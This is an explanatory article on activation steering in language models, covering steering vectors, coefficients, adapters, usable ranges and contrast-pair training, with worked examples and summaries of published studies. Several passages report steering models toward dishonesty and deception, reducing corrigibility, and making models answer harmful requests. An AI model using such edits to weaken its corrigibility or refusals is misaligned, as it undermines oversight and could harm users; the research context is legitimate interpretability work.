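# Training steering interventions with controllable strength in language models

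## What is a steering intervention, and what does its coefficient do?

A steering intervention is an edit to a language model that shifts the model's behaviour along a chosen axis, such as from honest to dishonest or from flattering to blunt. The edit changes either the model's weights, which are set during training, or its activations, which the model computes anew for each text. Most such edits are multiplied by a number called the coefficient, written α here. (Papers also call it the steering factor, the multiplier or the injection coefficient.) Its size sets the strength of the edit and its sign sets the direction, so varying α should produce a range of models from a single intervention, with the unedited model at α = 0. In practice, behaviour often doesn't follow the coefficient in this way.

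### Layers, hidden states and the next token

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these lists. Most layers have an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately.

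*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes its input from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output back to that sum. After any layer, the stream at a given token is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state, h, a vector whose length is the model's width. In GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, h has 1,600 entries.

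At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token by a learned matrix U. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(Uh)

The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. An honest or flattering answer is a long series of such draws, so an intervention has to work by changing the token probabilities. The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because anything added to it at a middle layer remains part of the input to every later layer, unless a later layer cancels it.

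*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of adapting a model by whether they change its weights (fine-tuning), its input (prompting) or its activations (which it calls steering). It cites as an advantage of activation edits that an operator can apply, adjust or remove them immediately without changing the underlying model. The formulas below show that the distinction between editing weights and editing activations is less sharp than these labels suggest.

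### How activation addition computes its vector

The simplest intervention needs no training. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as activation addition. The method starts with two prompts that differ along the axis of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens. It runs the model on each and records the hidden states h₊ and h₋ entering a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference, v = h₊ − h₋. When the model runs on the user's prompt, the method adds αv to the hidden states entering the same layer, lined up with the start of the prompt, and the rest of the computation proceeds as usual. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

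A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead. Each of their pairs repeats one multiple-choice question and differs only in the answer letter at the end: one letter stands for the behaviour, the other for its opposite. Their vector is

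v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

where D is the set of questions, p is a question, c₊ and c₋ are the two answer letters, and a(·) is the hidden state at the answer letter in the chosen layer. This equals the mean hidden state on one side of the contrast minus the mean on the other, hence the name difference-in-means vector. Panickssery and her co-authors add it, times the multiplier, at every token position after the user's prompt. Making one vector took them less than five minutes on a single graphics processor, because the method needs no gradients.

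The vector v in h + αv can come from gradient descent instead of a subtraction. Gradient descent adjusts v until adding it makes the wanted texts more probable. This method is the older of the two. Turner and colleagues recount that Nishant Subramani and colleagues used it to extract steering vectors in 2022. Even earlier, researchers changed facial expressions in image-generating networks by moving an internal vector along a fixed direction.

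### Where the coefficient enters

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, set out three trainable forms of intervention side by side, each with a steering factor in it. In a common notation they look like this:

| Intervention | Without steering | With coefficient α | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, fixed or trained | h | h + αv | αv |
| ReFT edit (LoReFT) | h | h + αRᵀ(Mh + b − Rh) | αRᵀ(Mh + b − Rh) |
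| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | Wh | (W + αBA)h | αBAh |

The last column of the table shows that a vector produces the same shift whatever h is, while the shifts from the other two interventions depend on h. The table omits a bias term that Wu and her co-authors attach to the vector and that α does not multiply.

*ReFT* (2024) proposed representation finetuning (ReFT), an alternative to fine-tuning weights that trains fewer parameters. Its main variant, LoReFT, edits a hidden state h along a small number of directions, r. These directions are the rows of a matrix R, which are orthogonal and have length one, so Rh gives the coordinates of h along them. A learned matrix M and vector b compute target coordinates, Mh + b, from the same hidden state. LoReFT then uses Rᵀ to map the difference, Mh + b − Rh, back into the full space and adds the result to h.

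The original method has no adjustable coefficient, which amounts to α = 1, and the edit then closes the gap exactly. With a coefficient, the r coordinates become

(1 − α)Rh + α(Mh + b)

so α = 0.5 goes halfway to the target, α = 2 overshoots it by the full gap, and α = −1 moves the same distance the wrong way. Only the value α = 1 has a target built into it. Everything else is interpolation or extrapolation.

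Low-rank adapters also began as a way to fine-tune a model while training far fewer parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. For a square matrix 12,288 entries wide, the width the paper gives for the largest GPT-3 model, full fine-tuning would adjust about 151 million numbers. A rank-one correction needs 24,576, and *LoRA* reports that a rank of one or two can be enough. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect. After training, one can add BA to W, and later subtract it to recover the original model.

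The α in the LoRA paper is different from the steering coefficient. It appears in the factor α/r, stays constant throughout training and acts much like a learning rate. The steering coefficient is an additional multiplier that a user can change from one query to the next.

An adapter attaches to a weight matrix. The residual stream has no weight matrix because it is only a sum, so adapters sit inside the attention or feed-forward blocks and change the stream through those blocks' outputs.

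Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write all of these edits to a linear layer as one formula:

next state = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

An adapter changes a layer's weight matrix, while a steering vector changes its bias. Fine-tuning can change both, and weight steering scales the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights by a coefficient. Adding a vector at every position is therefore a small weight edit, and the methods differ in whether the shift depends on h. This equivalence is exact within a single linear layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) extends it to weight changes more broadly, but only to first order, and warns that it may fail when the changes are large, as they can be when the steering coefficient is turned up.

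### Two hidden states, worked through

Suppose hidden states have two entries, where the first holds some fact about the text unrelated to honesty and the second tracks honesty. Take two states, p = (2, 1) and q = (−1, 2).

The steering vector is v = (0, 1), so it adds α to the second entry. For the adapter, B is the column (0, 1), A is the row (1, 0), and W is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. Then BAh = (0, h₁), where h₁ is the first entry of h, so the adapter adds α times the first entry to the second.

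| α | p with vector | q with vector | p with adapter | q with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| 0 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (−1, 3) | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (−1, 4) | (2, 5) | (−1, 0) |

For every unit of α, the vector moves both states up by one, while the adapter moves p up by two and q down by one. The adapter does not move a state whose first entry is zero. The direction of an adapter's shift therefore depends on the sign of α times Ah, not on the sign of α alone. This can be an advantage, since training can in principle produce an adapter that has a strong effect on texts where honesty matters and none on recipes. But the same coefficient now has different effects on different inputs, and training has to make those effects agree.

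Averages can hide the disagreement. Under the adapter, the mean honesty entry of the two states rises steadily from 1 to 1.5, 2 and 2.5 as α goes from −1 to 2, even though q falls at every step.

A LoReFT edit instead has a target for the second entry, say 3. At α = 1, the second entry becomes 3 in both states, whatever its starting value. At α = 2, it becomes 5 in p and 4 in q, so p, which started out less honest than q, ends up more honest.

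Equal shifts in the hidden state also do not produce equal shifts in behaviour. Say the model is about to choose between an honest and a dishonest token, and the second entry is the honest token's score minus the dishonest token's. With the vector, the probability that p leads to the honest token is then 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 at the four coefficients, so each equal shift adds less than the one before. In a real model, the steered state also passes through many more layers, most of them nonlinear, before it reaches the output, so a larger coefficient is not guaranteed to have a larger effect on behaviour.

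### Direction, order, usable range and coherence

The function s(α) gives the average amount of the behaviour over a set of test prompts when the coefficient is α. Whether the coefficient controls the behaviour depends on four properties.

An intervention gives bidirectional control if positive and negative values of the coefficient α move the score s to opposite sides of s(0), the unsteered model's score. An intervention that makes a model more honest at α = 1 does not necessarily make it less honest at α = −1.

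An intervention gives ordered control over a stated range if a larger coefficient always gives a larger s within that range. If the range extends to both sides of zero, order implies direction. An intervention can still have direction without order, for example if s jumps at α = 1 and falls halfway back at α = 2 while staying above s(0) throughout.

Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with multipliers of −1, 0 and 1, and measured the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour over 50 questions. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes to oneself, the probability rose with the multiplier, from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, the values were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction lowered the probability.

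Three settings are a weak test of order. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measure order across more settings with Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that is +1 when every increase in the coefficient raises the behaviour and −1 when every increase lowers it. Even when ρ is close to +1, a step or two may be out of order. Because ρ is computed on averages, it can also miss individual prompts that behave as q did above.

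The usable range is the interval of coefficients where the effect is big enough to matter and the text is still good. Outside it, weak steering fails to change behaviour and strong steering degrades performance (*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026). Coefficients have no common scale, because halving v and doubling α gives the same intervention. Turner and colleagues report coefficients typically below 15 in size, and Panickssery and colleagues used 1 and 2. Chen and colleagues, who tested the same difference-in-means method as a baseline, went up to 180 on two models and 20 on a third. A usable range is therefore specific to one vector at one layer of one model, and comparing an α of 2 across papers is meaningless without the lengths of the vectors and hidden states.

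The coefficient's usable range usually ends where the steered text loses coherence, meaning that it no longer stays fluent and on topic. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their multipliers for this reason, after both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger ones made the open-ended answers worse.

Xu and colleagues try to measure the wanted effect and the damage separately. For each query they prepare a matched pair of answers, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. *Preference* is the log ratio of the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. *Utility* depends on the sum of those probabilities, because a model that gives little probability to either review is presumably about to write something other than a review. This split assumes that the two quantities are independent, which may not be true. In their tests, vectors, adapters and direct weight edits all produced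 similar curves. Preference changed roughly linearly for small coefficients and then levelled off, while utility was highest when the coefficient was near zero and declined as it grew in either direction.

Incoherent output also makes the other measurements less trustworthy. For example, a garbled answer may score low on sycophancy only because it no longer agrees with anybody. Even when the text is fluent, steering can have off-target effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour.

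### Why a dial, and why a prompt is not one

A developer who wants a model never to mention a competitor's product has little need for intermediate steering strengths, but one who wants to adjust sycophancy does. Chen et al. point out that reducing sycophancy too much can make a model needlessly adversarial and lead it to reject valid opinions, so the developer needs to be able to increase or decrease it by degrees. Adjustable strength is also useful because the right strength is seldom known in advance. If a higher coefficient consistently produces a stronger effect, an operator can start low and raise it until the behaviour is right or the text begins to suffer. Otherwise, the operator has to test every setting separately.

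A steering method can have a coefficient without offering gradual control over steering strength. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method whose scaling factor saturates almost at once, so it works as an on/off switch. Its designers kept the factor fixed and varied the number of layers they steered, which smoothly increased the shift in the model's internal representations. They used this shift as a proxy for steering strength and did not measure the behaviour itself in that experiment.

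Activation additions can be "continuously weighted", as Turner and colleagues put it, whereas a token is either in the prompt or absent from it. A user can write "be slightly more formal" or "be much more formal", but the wording doesn't define how much the two requests differ, and there is no setting halfway between them.

Prompts can also have strong effects, so the case for a coefficient rests more on graded control than on strength. In the same Llama 2 experiments, a system prompt asking for myopic behaviour (taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later) raised the myopia score from 0.49 to 0.81, while the steering vector alone raised it to 0.66. Using both raised it to 0.94. Steering worked better for reducing corrigibility. Subtracting the vector lowered that score from 0.57 to 0.45, while a prompt against corrigibility lowered it only to 0.53.

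Steering requires access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces generally do not provide, and the operator has to choose a layer as well as a coefficient. Turner and his co-authors concede that this makes their method less user-friendly than writing a prompt.

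## Why is activation addition hard to control by its coefficient?

As the coefficient of an untrained vector grows, the desired behaviour usually increases at first and then levels off or declines, while the text gets worse. How soon this happens depends on the behaviour, the vector and the prompt, so a coefficient that works well in one case can do nothing in another and produce gibberish in a third.

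### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* explains part of this pattern mathematically, using a simplified language model. In this model, a single matrix turns the hidden state directly into scores for the next token, with no further layers in between. The theory also assumes the following:

- Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept.
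- A token has a higher probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.
- The steering vector is a difference-in-means vector, computed from contexts that belong to the target concept and contexts that don't.

The paper acknowledges that the first assumption is unrealistic, since real contexts mix concepts, and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

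Under these assumptions, the effect of steering on a token z depends on a single number, which the paper calls the token's log-odds:

M(z) = (mean of log p(z) after positive contexts) − (mean of log p(z) after negative contexts)

Steering multiplies the token's original probability by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

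Differentiating this with respect to α shows how each token responds:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × [M(z) − M̄(α)]

Here M̄(α) is the average log-odds over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token gains probability only while its log-odds are above this average. As α increases, steering moves probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so the average rises past the log-odds of one token after another. The probability of most tokens therefore rises to a peak and then falls, which the paper calls a "bump". Only the token with the highest log-odds keeps gaining probability however large α becomes.

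The assumptions also make M positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token, so off-target tokens peak at a lower coefficient than target tokens. The total probability of the target concept always increases with α, following an S-shaped curve, even though most of its individual tokens eventually become less likely. The coefficient therefore gives ordered control over the concept in this idealised model.

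The cost of steering appears in the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. For small coefficients, it increases by approximately

½ α² × (variance of the log-odds over next tokens, averaged over contexts)

The change in loss has no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already predicts its training data as well as possible. A small step in either direction therefore raises the loss only slightly, but doubling the step quadruples the increase. This result concerns prediction of ordinary text, so steering could still improve the behaviour the operator cares about.

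### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose a user asks a model how its day was, and the model can begin its answer with "wonderful", "fine" or a stray hyphen. The unsteered probabilities are 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01. We want to steer towards joy, so "wonderful" is the only target token.

A clean joy vector might give the three tokens log-odds of 1, −1 and −1. Now suppose the joyful texts used to compute the vector also happened to contain many hyphens. The log-odds might then be 1, −1 and 2. The formula above gives these probabilities:

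| α | "wonderful", clean vector | "wonderful", contaminated vector | "fine", contaminated vector | Hyphen, contaminated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

With the clean vector, the probability of "wonderful" levels off as it approaches one.

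With the contaminated vector, the probability peaks at about 0.54 when α is roughly 1.7, then falls as the hyphen becomes more likely. By α = 5 it is 0.06, lower than without steering. The two vectors are hard to tell apart at α = 1, so an operator who tested only that setting would have little warning of this drop. The contaminated vector also raises cross-entropy more, because the variance of its log-odds is 0.44 instead of 0.36.

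The theory rules out this second case by assuming that no token outside the target concept has positive log-odds, but a vector computed from real text may not satisfy that assumption.

### What happens in real models

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* also reports tests on eleven models, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and lying. The bumps appeared across models, though in early layers the tokens involved often had little to do with the concept. The researchers estimated concept probability by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asking another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, as predicted, but the appendix describes this prediction as only "more often true than false". Early layers gave the most erratic results, and lying gave messier curves than joy. In some failures,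 the most probable token was a punctuation mark, as in the worked example.

Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, formed the predicted U shape near α = 0 in every model. It levelled off at large coefficients because real transformers, unlike the simplified model, normalise hidden states, rescaling them to a standard size before each block. If v is as long as h, then at α = 20 the added vector is twenty times as long as h, which carries the information about the prompt, and rescaling shrinks that information to almost nothing. The paper proves that when steering applies to every token position, the next-token distribution in the limit of large α depends only on the direction of v and not on the prompt.

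In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, formatting habits and imitations of public figures. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. As the coefficient increased, trait expression rose to a peak at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question dropped sharply and approached zero at the largest values.

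The difference between the S-curve and the inverted U may come partly from the judges. The judge in the first study had instructions to count any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. A string of repeated joyful words would pass that test at any coefficient. Bas and Novak gave their judge a separate rubric for each trait, which gibberish is less likely to satisfy.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that told the model whom to imitate or how to behave. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, so the gaps may be smaller with a well-chosen coefficient.

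Steering matched prompting on some kinds of behaviour and fell far behind on others:

| Kind of behaviour | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. I would not rely heavily on their ranking of the categories, because their coefficient sweep gives a different one. In the sweep, persona archetypes and formatting habits peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both rankings.

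### How reliability varies between behaviours and inputs

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines why the same method works for some behaviours and fails for others. Braun tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, with each dataset covering a different behaviour, such as myopia. For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions.

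The outcome measure was the score of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the score of the opposite answer. An input is "anti-steerable" if adding the vector lowers this difference, moving the model away from the behaviour. Braun also ranked how steerable the behaviours were by how steeply the average difference rose over seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.

Two geometric properties of the training data predicted success:

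- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine similarity between v and the difference for each individual pair. It is 1 if all the pairs point the same way and near 0 if they are mostly perpendicular to v. For the six most steerable behaviours the agreement was high. For the six least steerable ones, the differences were scattered, and some were perpendicular to v.
- **Separability** describes how well the positive and negative hidden states separate along v. Braun divided the distance between the two means by the typical spread around them. For steerable behaviours the two groups formed distinct clusters, while for the others they overlapped.

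Both properties correlated significantly with a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs. An operator can calculate them before steering, so they are useful as a warning.

Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relationship between the gap between positive and negative examples and the resulting trait score (r = −0.045 over 50 behaviours). The two findings are compatible because only Braun's measure accounts for how spread out the examples on each side are, and a wide gap means little if that spread is even wider.

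Even where a vector works, the prompt can cancel its effect. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, studied the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters to score each character on each trait. They then used linear regression to find the direction in the hidden states that best predicted each trait's scores. Like difference-in-means vectors, these directions are fixed and need no gradient training.

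Adding a vector at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, gave coherent text only when |α| was at most 0.4. Beyond that, the model produced gibberish. (The figure applies only to these vectors and this way of adding them.)

Within the safe range, Frising and Balcells asked the model to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. The choices changed in steps, at unevenly spaced coefficients. A vector based on hidden states averaged over the prompt moved the choices in a consistent order. A version based on the model's answers was less reliable, and one based on the last token of the prompt failed. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any coefficient. The researchers also saw little effect in open-ended answers, which they only inspected by eye.

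The same directions were good at detecting personality, cleanly separating adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait. A direction that can be used to read a trait from the hidden states therefore does not necessarily control it.

### Three possible causes

**The behaviour may have no single direction.** If sycophancy about politics and sycophancy about poetry shift the hidden state in different ways, the average of the two shifts may not work well for either. Braun favours this explanation, which would predict low directional agreement. Frising and Balcells suggest that a trait might occupy several directions, or that its relationship to the hidden state might be nonlinear.

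But this evidence is indirect, because directional agreement would also be low if every pair contained the same honesty direction along with many unrelated differences. A more direct test would compare the best fixed vector with a more flexible edit on the behaviours where steering fails. Neither Braun nor Frising and Balcells made this comparison.

**The vector may contain other differences between the texts.** Averaging over many pairs removes differences that vary randomly between pairs, but not those that all the pairs share. Bas and Novak's results suggest that random differences matter when data are scarce. In their vegan persona example, vectors made from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets tolerated stronger steering. This is to be expected, because the coefficient multiplies the noise in v along with everything else.

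More data helps only up to a point. In Braun's tests, about 150 pairs produced nearly the same vector as 500 pairs for most datasets, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Some behaviours were still hard to steer with 250 pairs, so random noise can't be the main reason for the difficulty.

Shared differences are harder to rule out. Braun compared seven types of training prompt, made by combining three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, the seven types produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions. But the vectors performed about equally well overall, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy with the others. If the prompt format were the main problem, changing it should have made some of the difficult behaviours easier to steer.

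However, all seven types used the same underlying questions, so the questions themselves may still have contaminated the results. Braun recounts that Tan and colleagues (2024), in earlier experiments, traced part of the unreliability to the model's bias toward particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data were balanced. They also found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in two different models. This suggests that the problem comes from the dataset, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the behaviour or the texts chosen to represent it.

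Sometimes a suitable direction may exist, but the difference in means may miss it. Braun illustrates this with two elongated clusters that overlap along the line between their means but separate cleanly along another line.

**The shift may leave the range of normal hidden states.** Later layers learned to process the states that occur in ordinary text, and a large coefficient produces states unlike any of them. In the extreme case, the output no longer depends on the prompt. The falling coherence in Bas and Novak's tests and the gibberish beyond 0.4 in the Big Five study fit this explanation, although neither study measured how far the steered states were from normal ones.

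This cause does not explain failures at small coefficients well. With a difference-in-means vector, α = 1 moves the average negative state exactly onto the average positive state, which is not extreme. If inputs are anti-steerable at that strength, the problem is more likely the direction.

### Choosing the strength for each input

One response is to keep the vector and choose its coefficient more carefully. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* recommends finding the largest coefficient at which the text doesn't degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps cross-entropy within a set limit. This narrows the search but still produces one coefficient for all prompts, even though the paper's theory implies that the best value differs between prompts.

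Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, instead calculate a new coefficient at each steered layer and token position. They collect hidden states from prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour, and measure how far any new state h is from this group. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance d, counts a deviation as large if it is large compared with the group's usual spread in that direction. The coefficient is then

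α = the largest value for which d(h + αv) ≤ ε

where the limit ε is the distance that 95% of the group's own states fall within. To make the distances meaningful, the method first compresses the hidden states to a smaller number of dimensions. This turns the condition into a quadratic equation in α, which is quick to solve. If no coefficient brings the state within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest. It also skips layers where v is poor at telling positive from negative examples.

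In one dimension, suppose states showing the behaviour centre on 5, the limit is a distance of 2 from that centre, and v = 1. The method moves every state to 7. A state at 1 gets α = 6, a state at 4 gets α = 3, and a state at 8, already beyond the limit, gets α = −1.

Vogels and colleagues compared this with difference-in-means vectors at fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA, an earlier method that also adapts the strength to the input. They used six models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, or, if steering made things worse overall, minus the share of good answers that it spoiled. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the text is more plausible. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

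| Method | Score, single-token answers | Score, open-ended answers | Perplexity, open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed, α = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |

Adapting the strength therefore produced a considerably larger effect with a small loss in plausibility. The detailed results also show that a fixed vector can have a narrow usable range. In one open-ended task, which aimed to make the models answer harmful requests, raising the coefficient from 1 to 1.5 reduced the score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.73 to 0.05.

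The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed coefficients and did not tune them for each task. On that task, the fixed vector at α = 1 still beat In-Distribution Steering on three of the six models and gave lower perplexity on all six. Staying within the limit also does not prevent harm. In-Distribution Steering roughly halved the number of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the fixed vectors slightly improved its results.

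Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's worst failures to excessive strength. On the harmful-request task with Gemma 2 2B, MERA had an average coefficient of 0.28 and a perplexity of 18.1, compared with 0.12 and 7.9 for their own method. But MERA used almost the same average strength on the other two open-ended tasks without failing this way. The amount of steering that a model tolerates evidently depends on the input. This supports choosing the strength case by case, but it also makes the average coefficient a poor predictor of whether steering will be too strong.

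Per-input strength mainly addresses the third cause, the shift out of the normal range. Every state still moves along the same v, so the method can't help much if v points the wrong way or if the behaviour needs several directions. The operator also no longer sets the coefficient directly and can adjust only the limit ε. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, raising ε improved the steering score only slightly. The method is better at finding a strong setting that keeps the text readable than at providing a range of settings between weak and strong.

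## How can contrast pairs replace hand-labelled data?

Adjusting the strength of an intervention doesn't help if its direction is wrong, and the direction comes from the training texts. Training an honesty intervention, for example, requires knowing which texts are honest and which are dishonest. Labelling answers by hand is slow, and it becomes unreliable when people can't judge the answers. Contrast pairs reduce the work, because one decision about how two texts should differ can produce hundreds of examples.

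### From labelled answers to a pair of words

Contrastive activation addition requires the most human effort. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from a human-written dataset for testing risky behaviour in AI systems. In one example, the model reads that its developers want it to use more slang and must say whether it consents. Someone has to record that "yes" is the corrigible answer, and label the answers to every other question too. For hallucination and refusal, the researchers had GPT-4 write the questions.

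A single answer letter appears to be enough to represent a behaviour. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after the letter, it typically justified that answer. After a sycophantic letter, for example, it gave reasons for agreeing with users it would normally contradict.

Wu and colleagues replace the human annotator with another model. Their training method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), needs a preferred and a rejected response to the same instruction. If the concept is "terms related to apple trees", GPT-4o mini writes an answer that includes such terms, and the dataset pairs it with an ordinary answer. Each concept has 72 such pairs. Training makes the apple-tree answer more probable when the steering coefficient is positive, and the ordinary answer more probable when it is negative.

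Even the concepts were produced largely automatically. They are based on features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate components, and a language model described each feature. The drawback is that the steered model learns from text it would rarely write itself. Wu and colleagues say they have not yet tried generating the examples with that model.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) removes the responses altogether. The training data are 800 pairs of prompts made from a template, and the prompts in each pair differ by one word, "honest" or "dishonest". Clark counts those two words as the only choices a person makes.

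### How an incomplete contrast pair works

Clark calls these prompts incomplete contrast pairs because they stop before the model answers. A pair produces a training signal in four steps:

1. A program puts "You are honest" and "You are dishonest" in front of the same question, such as "What is the capital of France?"
2. The model processes both prompts but generates nothing.
3. The program records the hidden state at the final token of each prompt, h₊ for the honest one and h₋ for the dishonest one.
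4. It subtracts them to get Δh = h₊ − h₋.

Both prompts end with the same question and the same final token. Clark estimates that the two hidden states are about 95% identical. The difference is what remains of the persona word after the model has processed the question.

Stopping before the model answers keeps the answers out of the difference. If the model said "Paris" in one case and "Berlin" in the other, comparing the finished texts would include the difference between the two cities. The comparison would also depend on how each answer happened to be worded, whereas the end of the prompt is the same whatever the model answers.

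Up to this point, the procedure resembles activation addition, and averaging Δh over the pairs would give an ordinary difference-in-means vector. Clark instead uses the difference as a reference axis for training an adapter, which learns to shift the hidden states in opposite directions along that axis when α is 1 and −1. (The paper's text specifies the final token, but its pseudocode averages the difference over tokens, so anyone reproducing the method would have to check which one the code uses.)

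### Does the difference carry the behaviour?

Clark justifies this signal by considering how the model would continue each prompt. If one prompt leads to "Paris" and the other to "Berlin", some information must cause the difference, and at least part of that information must appear in Δh.

This is certainly true at the top layer for the first token of the answer. The final token's hidden state at that layer alone determines the probabilities, so identical states would give identical probabilities.

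The final token's states are less certain to differ at a middle layer, where the method might read the difference. Attention in later layers can still fetch information from earlier positions, including the persona word. The states could in principle be identical at layer 10 and diverge only at layer 20, when the model attends to "dishonest".

Longer answers create a similar problem. If both answers begin with "The capital of France is", the states at the end of the prompt may be nearly the same even at the top layer. The answers diverge five tokens later, when the model attends to the persona word again. Clark acknowledges that some of the relevant information may remain in what attention stores for earlier tokens, and the method does not steer this. This may be why Frising and Balcells had more success with a vector averaged over the whole prompt than with one from its last token.

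The argument also depends on the two prompts producing different behaviour, but safety-trained models often refuse to be dishonest or comment on the role ("As a dishonest person, I might..."). The difference could then partly represent playing a role or preparing to refuse. In one of Clark's tests on moral dilemmas, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model got the same average score whether it was told to be honest or dishonest. Yet an adapter trained on the honesty pairs moved that model's score in opposite directions. The difference evidently contained usable information that prompting did not bring out.

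Even if Δh contains the deciding information, it will also contain other information. Suppose each hidden state has two entries. The first records which persona word was in the prompt, and no later layer uses it. The second determines whether the answer is true. The honest prompt gives (4, 1) and the dishonest one gives (−4, −1), so Δh = (8, 2).

The first entry alone separates the two prompts perfectly, but it doesn't affect the answer. Most of the change made by steering along Δh is therefore wasted, because raising the second entry by 1 also raises the first by 4. Rescaling then shrinks everything else in the state, including its information about the question. The direction (0, 1) would change the answer without this side effect. Subtracting the two states can't find that direction, because they don't show which entry the later layers use. Gradient descent can find it because it works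 backwards from changes in the output.

Real contrast data show the same problem. Panickssery and colleagues found that the hidden states of their multiple-choice pairs always separated by answer letter, "A" or "B", whatever the behaviour. They separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers, often suddenly. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, for example, they separated by refusal at layer 10 but not at layer 9. A program that checked only whether the two sides of the data were separable would have accepted the earlier layers too.

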